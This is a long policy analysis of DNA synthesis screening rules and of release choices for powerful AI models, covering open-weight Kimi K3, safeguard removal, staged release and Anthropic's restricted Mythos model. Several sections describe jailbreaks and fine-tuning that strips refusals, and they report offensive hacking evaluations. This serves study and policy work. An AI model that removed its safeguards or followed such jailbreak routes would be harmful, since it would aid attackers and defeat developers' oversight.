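RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways for a government to get more suppliers to screen orders: voluntary guidance, conditions on public money, and a rule that binds them all. Britain uses guidance, the United States has attached conditions to its research funding, and the European Union is considering a binding rule.

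| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Proposed Biotech Act | Guidance of October 2024 |
| Who has to comply | Laboratories with federal life-science funding, and the suppliers they buy from | Companies dealing in certain high-risk products, if the act passes | Nobody |
| Benchtop machines | New machines must refuse unapproved jobs | The proposal covers them | The guidance covers them |
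| Position in late 2026 | Taking effect in stages, fully in October 2027 | Not yet law | Ministers considering legislation |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that also applied to federally funded research. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out 15 months after the order's deadline.

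*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that laboratories with federal life-science funding may now buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now maintain the list of sequences and test the screening software. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

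These penalties are serious for a university but don't affect companies or individuals who use private money. A supplier that sells only to such customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was not sure that NIST would get the funding.

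The policy could still affect suppliers abroad. It controls what American laboratories buy, unlike the old limits on encryption exports, so a German DNA company that wants to sell to them has to meet the same standard as an American one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but less so for small ones that sell only in their own countries.

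Industry has also supported restrictions on DNA synthesis, though it opposed them on encryption. Companies that screen DNA orders lose sales when their competitors don't have to, so many of them want the law to cover everyone. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter.

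Bills before Congress would do this. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, one from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, and would require audits and tests in which experts try to fool the system. A House bill went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the House bill with a Senate one and pass the result early in the next Congress.

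The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of it concerns the industry's competitiveness, but White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that it would also introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. One reason given in the proposal, which the Council of the EU has published, is that national screening rules differ or don't exist. Health ministers first debated the act on 16 June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported, but that day they agreed a position only on a companion law about genetically modified microbes and other matters. The legislative tracker BILL's *European Biotech Act* shows the main act still at its first reading in the European Parliament.

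Britain has had screening guidance for DNA suppliers, their customers and makers of benchtop machines since October 2024. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* describes it as voluntary. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), one option ministers were considering in August was to amend existing laws to make laboratories that produce DNA check their customers and report to the authorities.

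### Machines on the laboratory bench

A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesiser and make DNA without ordering it from anyone. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, who worked on the Microsoft study, notes that American policy had encouraged the machines' makers to screen their buyers. But a respectable buyer can have a careless or malicious employee, and checking the buyer once does not show what the machine makes later.

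The new American policy deals with this by requiring the machine itself to reject any job that an approved screener has not authorised. The machine may work offline only under limited conditions that NIST has verified. These rules are very close to Phoenix and Treder's plan for a restricted nanofactory.

The restriction should be easier to maintain on a DNA synthesiser than on a nanofactory, mainly because a synthesiser can't make another synthesiser. If laboratories had 10,000 restricted machines, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of having its controls defeated, the chance of any breach in a year would be about 1%. For a billion nanofactories to carry the same overall risk, each one's chance of a breach would have to be 100,000 times lower. Anyone who did defeat a synthesiser's controls would have only one unrestricted machine, which would wear out and need a steady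 supply of chemicals. Some models use kits that only the manufacturer sells, so the manufacturer could stop supplying a customer it no longer trusted.

The policy has no effect on machines that laboratories already own. Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many of these are in use and could still be misused. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. New machines are also spreading to countries where American funding rules have little influence. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* reports that the French manufacturer DNA Script has found a distributor in India for its in-house synthesis system.

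Cheaper synthesis also weakens screening by suppliers. The price of made-to-order DNA has fallen from several dollars a nucleotide around 2000 to less than ten cents. The cost of questioning a suspicious customer has not fallen nearly as fast, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's revenue, and a supplier that skips it gains a bigger advantage. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of that advantage within its jurisdiction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) doubts that enforcement can keep up with the falling technical barriers.

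Skill also remains scarce, and that scarcity may have protected the world more than anything else so far. But skill is harder to regulate than a machine. The British government warned in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) that new technologies are making the skills and knowledge for high-risk research easier to acquire, and that policy is not adapting fast enough. If AI can guide a beginner through work that used to need an experienced virologist, screening will have to stop people who are now held back by a lack of skill.

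DNA synthesis will probably remain a useful control point as long as most laboratories find it easier to order genes than to make them. That could be many years, since a company with large machines can usually make DNA more cheaply than its customers can. Once benchtop machines can make long, accurate DNA cheaply, control will depend on the restrictions built into them. Governments have a reason to require those restrictions now, while there are few of these machines, because any sold without them may stay in use for years.

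Even a complete screening system would miss some threats because, as Gronvall points out, synthesis is not the only way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. If a dangerous order did get through, the first sign might be people falling ill. Nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading, though vaccines and quarantine can sometimes contain it. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, and Britain has begun to spend some. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, will work first on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

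## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be undone

A company that publishes an AI model's weights gives them to everyone at once and can't get them back, whereas a company that makes DNA to order can question a customer before shipping anything. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3, which people had been able to use over a network for 11 days. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and that Moonshot also published a technical report and three of the systems it used for training.

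Four days earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reported on how well K3 could hack into computers. Neither government body has authority over a Chinese company, so they could warn people about the model but not delay its release.

### How well Kimi K3 could hack

In one test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for progress. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Those models managed to run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases,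 while K3 did not manage it in any.

The other test was an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28 or 29. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times.

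The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies therefore concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. A separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found K3 much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, though K3 had no verified successes on a harder set of tasks.

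K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The agencies tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, so the 76% result comes from versions the public can't use. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because anyone with enough AI chips can run the model that got 32%.

The best closed models may also be the wrong comparison for K3. Bengio and colleagues discuss judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger from models and other tools people already have. By that standard, K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, and K3 was a moderate improvement on it. But Bengio and colleagues warn that many small steps can add up to a large increase in risk, even if each looks acceptable.

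Within four months, in November, Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed model from June that the American company Anthropic offers only to chosen users. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

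Closed models had also improved by then, and the best were still several months ahead. That lead matters to companies competing for customers, but a hospital with an outdated network has more reason to care about the models attackers can already download.

### How fast the file spreads

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, copying them takes

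1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 12,480 seconds

or about three and a half hours. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need a day and a half, and the file fits on one two-terabyte disk. On the day of the release, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. To withdraw the model, Moonshot would have had to persuade all of them, as well as everyone who had saved a copy without telling anybody.

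Meta, the owner of Facebook, had tried to be more selective in February 2023 with a set of models called LLaMA. Researchers could apply for the weights, and those Meta approved had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files, some 220 gigabytes, on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Within another week or so, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

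That July, Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2. The leak did no known serious harm, probably because the models were weak by today's standards. But Meta had vetted the people it gave the weights to, and one breach made that vetting pointless.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own computers has four powers that it loses, or mostly loses, when it publishes the weights.

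| Power | While the developer runs the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | It can look for abuse in what users ask | It sees only the people who still use its own service |
| Updates | It can fix the model for everyone at once | Each person with a copy decides whether to switch |
| Bans | It can close a user's account | A banned user can run a copy |
| Withdrawal | It can switch the model off | It can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs |

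In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version for everyone who used the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release.

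Developers keep some legal power. K3's licence requires companies that sell access to AI models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Large companies are the most likely to obey, so Moonshot could in principle use these agreements to demand monitoring or bans. TechInformed notes that the commercial conditions do not apply to organisations that use K3 only internally.

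A licence does little to stop people who are willing to break it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers had used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that licence restrictions often disappear when people alter a model and upload it again. It suggests that developers study abuse of their own hosted service for clues to how people use downloaded copies. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, though a determined user can remove it.

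For many users, the developer's loss of control is a reason to choose an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts it as a benefit that a provider can't change or discontinue a model once somebody has downloaded it. A hospital can also run such a model without sending patients' records to another company. If Moonshot could switch off every copy of K3 remotely, K3 would be safer to release, but those users would have less reason to want it.

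### How well safeguards survive

Developers mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This changes how the model responds without erasing the knowledge, and a little more training can undo the change. Developers may also supply filters that check requests and answers, but these are separate programs that anyone who downloads the model can leave out.

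In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models with their safeguards removed. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the *Irish Times* reprint of the *Financial Times* article, says that the *Financial Times* removed the safeguards from one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

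Newer models have done no better. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

These tests measured whether the models would answer, not whether the answers would help anyone do harm. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new abilities, so a weak model remains weak. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. Ten minutes' work on a model like K3 could therefore matter much more than the same work on the original LLaMA. Most users don't have to do the work themselves, because one person can alter the file and share it with everyone else, as with gun files.

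Some researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove by training a model so that undoing them should take nearly as much effort as training it again. So far, a few steps of further training have broken many of these defences. Researchers' tests can also make a defence look more durable than it is. Another method, called unlearning, is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but it tends to hide the knowledge instead. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that developers can only hope to make tampering too much trouble for most people.

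Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, since an attacker can't bring back knowledge a model never had. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences developers add afterwards.

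Those models were about 400 times smaller than K3, and the method does not always work. OpenAI's researchers tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it made little difference. Filtering seems to work best when a developer can leave out a whole area of science. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and computer security, and a model that knew nothing about software flaws would be a poor programmer. Filtering may therefore help least with hacking, the ability that the British and American agencies tested in K3.

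A user can also give a filtered model the missing information, for example by pasting in a scientific paper. The user must still find the right paper and know that it matters, which may stop a beginner but not an expert. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the *Financial Times* that a model trained without dangerous material may also fail to detect when somebody is using it for harm.

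A newer idea is to train a model so that its dangerous abilities sit in a separate part. The developer could then publish the model without that part and keep the full version for vetted users. Researchers have only shown that this works in small models.

Since safeguards are easy to remove, a developer should test what its model can do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies to be harmful and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. Testing such copies is a much better guide to the risk than testing the model as released. It can still miss risks, because people who download the model may have better training methods a year later, and the developer can't take the weights back.

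### Export rules that exempt published weights

A short-lived US Commerce Department rule, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It did not apply to published weights, because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because officials reasoned that nobody would bother to obtain them illegally. Every improvement in open-weight models therefore reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence.

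The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Under the rule, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to post them publicly. It makes sense not to license files that everybody already has, and the government reached the same conclusion about free encryption code in 2000. But weights are secret until the developer publishes them, and a licence could make a difference only before then. A government that required a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech lawsuit like Daniel Bernstein's, though the argument that weights are speech is weaker than it was for his source code.

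China's draft export controls of October 2026 also favour open release. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover 23 AI technologies but exempt anything already made public through open-source releases or scientific papers. Other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.

K3 would presumably be exempt, since its weights are already public. Even a simplified licence might give the Chinese government a chance to refuse the release of Moonshot's next Kimi model, depending on the final wording. Because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, such a refusal could hold back more of the dangerous releases than any US rule.

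The American government now runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Little is known about it, but MacCarthy (2026) says in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open-weight models. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models, but the chip maker Nvidia and a trade group for smaller technology companies campaigned against the idea. MacCarthy thinks this campaign was part of the reason for the exclusion.

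MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants the government to review them like any others. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. It would be odd to review the closed model and exempt the open-weight successor. If reviewers had time for only one, they should probably choose the successor, because Meta could still fix the closed model after release.

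### The case for open release

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open-weight models. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter concedes that a developer loses control of weights once it has released them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but says that a ban would be the wrong response.

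Much of the signatories' case is economic. A small company can build on an open-weight model without paying for training, and can adapt the model to its own work without depending on one supplier. Many signatories stand to gain from this, since they sell the chips and cloud services needed to run such models. But Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models, which free ones can undercut, so self-interest does not explain every signature.

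The letter also argues that openness makes AI safer. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. Defenders can run open-weight models on confidential systems, and outside researchers can examine the weights for flaws that a company might miss or conceal. If everyone depends on a few closed models, one break-in or failure could affect them all.

The signatories compare this to open-source software, in which many people find and repair mistakes, but the comparison is only partly right. Fixing a flaw in open-source software protects the users who install the new version. If researchers find that an open-weight model can help somebody build a weapon, releasing a corrected version does nothing about the old copies, and a person who wants the weapon will keep using one of those.

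How much open release helps defenders also depends on the kind of attack. A bank can use an open-weight model to find flaws in its own software and may be able to fix them within days. Protecting people against a new virus takes longer, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Open release is therefore easier to justify for a model that is good at hacking than for one that could help make a virus.

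The letter also warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. On this view, a ban in one country moves the risk elsewhere without reducing it. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that an American ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers" from using the models, since people elsewhere would still download them.

K3 largely supports this argument. Moonshot trained and published it in China, so a rule against American open-weight models would not have prevented its release. Such a rule might even have made K3 more popular, because American companies that wanted an open-weight model would have had fewer alternatives.

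MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people will always get hold of them. Most people download weights from a few large websites or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. A ban on a dangerous model would therefore make it much harder for ordinary users to find. That seems right for a model as large as K3, which few people could run at home. A ban would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group, and MacCarthy accepts that reaching them would take cooperation with other countries, especially China.

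The argument that restrictions only move the risk also assumes that another developer would soon publish an equally capable model. This is usually true of models well behind the best. Few companies can train a model close to the best, and fewer still are willing to publish its weights. When only three or four companies could release a model that capable, an agreement among them or pressure from their governments could delay the release of any such model.

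### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can always publish the weights of a closed model later, but it can't close a model whose weights it has published. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, this is a reason to wait. Suppose that openness is worth *B* a month to society, that there is a probability *p* that the model has a serious hidden danger, and that a delay of *t* months has a chance *d* of revealing it. If releasing such a model would do harm *H*, waiting is worthwhile when

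*d* × *p* × *H* > *B* × *t*

In an invented example, releasing a model would bring $100 million a month in benefits, there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden danger, and a two-month delay would give its developer an even chance of finding that danger. Waiting is worthwhile if the harm would exceed $40 billion. A small model that helps with homework could hardly do that much damage, so its developer might as well release it immediately, but a model that could help start a pandemic could do far more.

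Concerned about misuse, Z.AI released GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that K3 outscored, in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access over a network, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company could stop before each new stage, and the partners could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the model.

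The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI would make such decisions routine. Developers would publish models whose risk is broadly acceptable even with their safeguards removed. They would release riskier models in stages or only to some users, and withhold any that crossed a red line, such as giving serious help with biological weapons. Because developers can't add protections after release, the framework recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. But developers would still be judging their own products, often while a competitor was preparing a similar release.

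*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give that decision to regulators or an independent standards body, who would sort models into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety. A model's worst score would decide its tier, so a developer could not get a very capable model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. Anyone could download bottom-tier models. Top-tier models would stay with their host, which would let vetted organisations use them over a network and would keep records.

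Özcan and colleagues suggest a middle option in which researchers with suitable credentials could download weights that the public could not. They compare this to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who is asking for data and how they will protect it. Meta released LLaMA under a similar arrangement in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. If 500 laboratories had a copy and each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99%.

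Their other suggestion, which avoids this problem, is to have researchers work with the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they can run experiments but can't take the weights away. A sandbox costs money to run, and its owner can decide which experiments to allow, so researchers would lose some of the independence that makes open weights useful to them. These drawbacks may be acceptable for the most capable models, since the owner could still shut the sandbox down if something went wrong.

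## Claude Mythos: a closed model kept to chosen users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. A few dozen organisations would use it over a network to find and fix flaws in their own software, ideally before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic kept the weights, and so kept the control that Moonshot gave up when it published Kimi K3. But Anthropic could not stop other developers from training a model just as good.

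### Why Anthropic held the model back

To attack a program, a hacker has to find a flaw in it and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner would not allow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could do both, mostly without human help. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

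Anthropic was more worried by the model's ability to exploit flaws than by its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into exploits and link those into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The company's last public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for such dangers, said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands".

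Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the same attack the institute later used to test Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which the institute received later, finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. That version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Neither network had defenders, as in the later test of K3.

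Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and it did have a product to promote. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the true figure could be from 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measure how well a model writes exploits.

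The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations reported serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may have been searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open-weight models reproduced most of Anthropic's published analyses. These studies suggest that Mythos Preview was less exceptional at finding flaws than at exploiting them, although recognising an announced flaw is easier than finding it in the first place. Anthropic's case for withholding the model therefore depends mainly on the exploits.

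### More flaws than people could fix

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them as serious.

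Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Its figures for these projects show where a backlog formed.

| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Human experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
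| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to see the model's findings straight away. For the rest, somebody had to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it was, look for an existing fix and write a report. Maintainers needed about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports that other people had written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

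Anthropic expected that about 3,900 of the flaws it had already found would prove serious. If maintainers kept fixing 75 every six weeks or so, they would need more than six years to fix them all. That estimate is too high, since many of the reports were only a few weeks old and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But to finish within seven months, they would have had to work more than ten times as fast.

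Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code. Anthropic's customers used a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Fixes are slowest for free software that nearly everybody uses and few people are paid to maintain.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the best tools for defending software, so the enlarged programme reached only a tiny share of them. In October Anthropic replaced the programme with a scheme in which security teams apply for one of three levels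 of access.

### The order of 12 June

The government can also use a company's control over a closed model. On 9 June Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. It released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with more safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic turned the models off for all its customers because, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

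According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's article *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The firm adds that such an order is hard to follow because a foreign employee of an American company might use Fable 5 without ever logging in to it, through an office program that passes requests on automatically. The company would have to find every such program and work out who could reach it.

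The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. From what it had seen, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

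Anthropic also objected to the standard. It doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases if the standard applied to everybody. It aimed instead to make a general jailbreak very hard to find and to catch people who used one. For that purpose it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which some of them disliked. Before the launch, outside testers and government agencies had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures.

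Almost everything known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial. But its account does point to a real difficulty, because a programmer who wants to repair code and a hacker who wants to attack it can start with the same request, and a model that refuses both is of little use to defenders.

A few days before the end of June, the government let Anthropic partly restore Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

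In return, Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the company added a filter to block attempts to write exploits. The stricter safeguards also affected ordinary programmers, since the weaker Opus 4.8 would now answer some routine requests for coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026).

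The order shows how completely a closed model can be recalled. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But businesses lost an important tool on a Friday evening over a dispute they had no part in, which gave them another reason to prefer open-weight models.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the AI Security Institute's hardest short hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The institute's first report had given Mythos Preview 73%, so the three-point gap is little evidence that GPT-5.5 is better. GPT-5.5 also finished the attack on the simulated company network in two of ten attempts, and a later institute report gave three of ten.

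That made GPT-5.5 about as good as the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested. Epoch AI notes that the partners had the newer version, which was clearly better at writing exploits. Several early comparisons also hid the difference because they relied on tests on which both models scored near the maximum. By July OpenAI had closed this gap too. SC Media reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws later used to test Kimi K3.

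Anyone could pay to use GPT-5.5, but only people who could get past its safeguards could use it to catch up with Mythos Preview's chosen users. The institute's testers found a general jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. A skilled attacker may therefore have had something close to Mythos Preview within weeks, though OpenAI could have watched for abuse and closed the attacker's account.

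Open-weight models matter more for how long the head start lasts because their safeguards are easy to remove. The table gives four estimates of how far these models lag behind closed ones. Three are by Epoch AI, which lists them in *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
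| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

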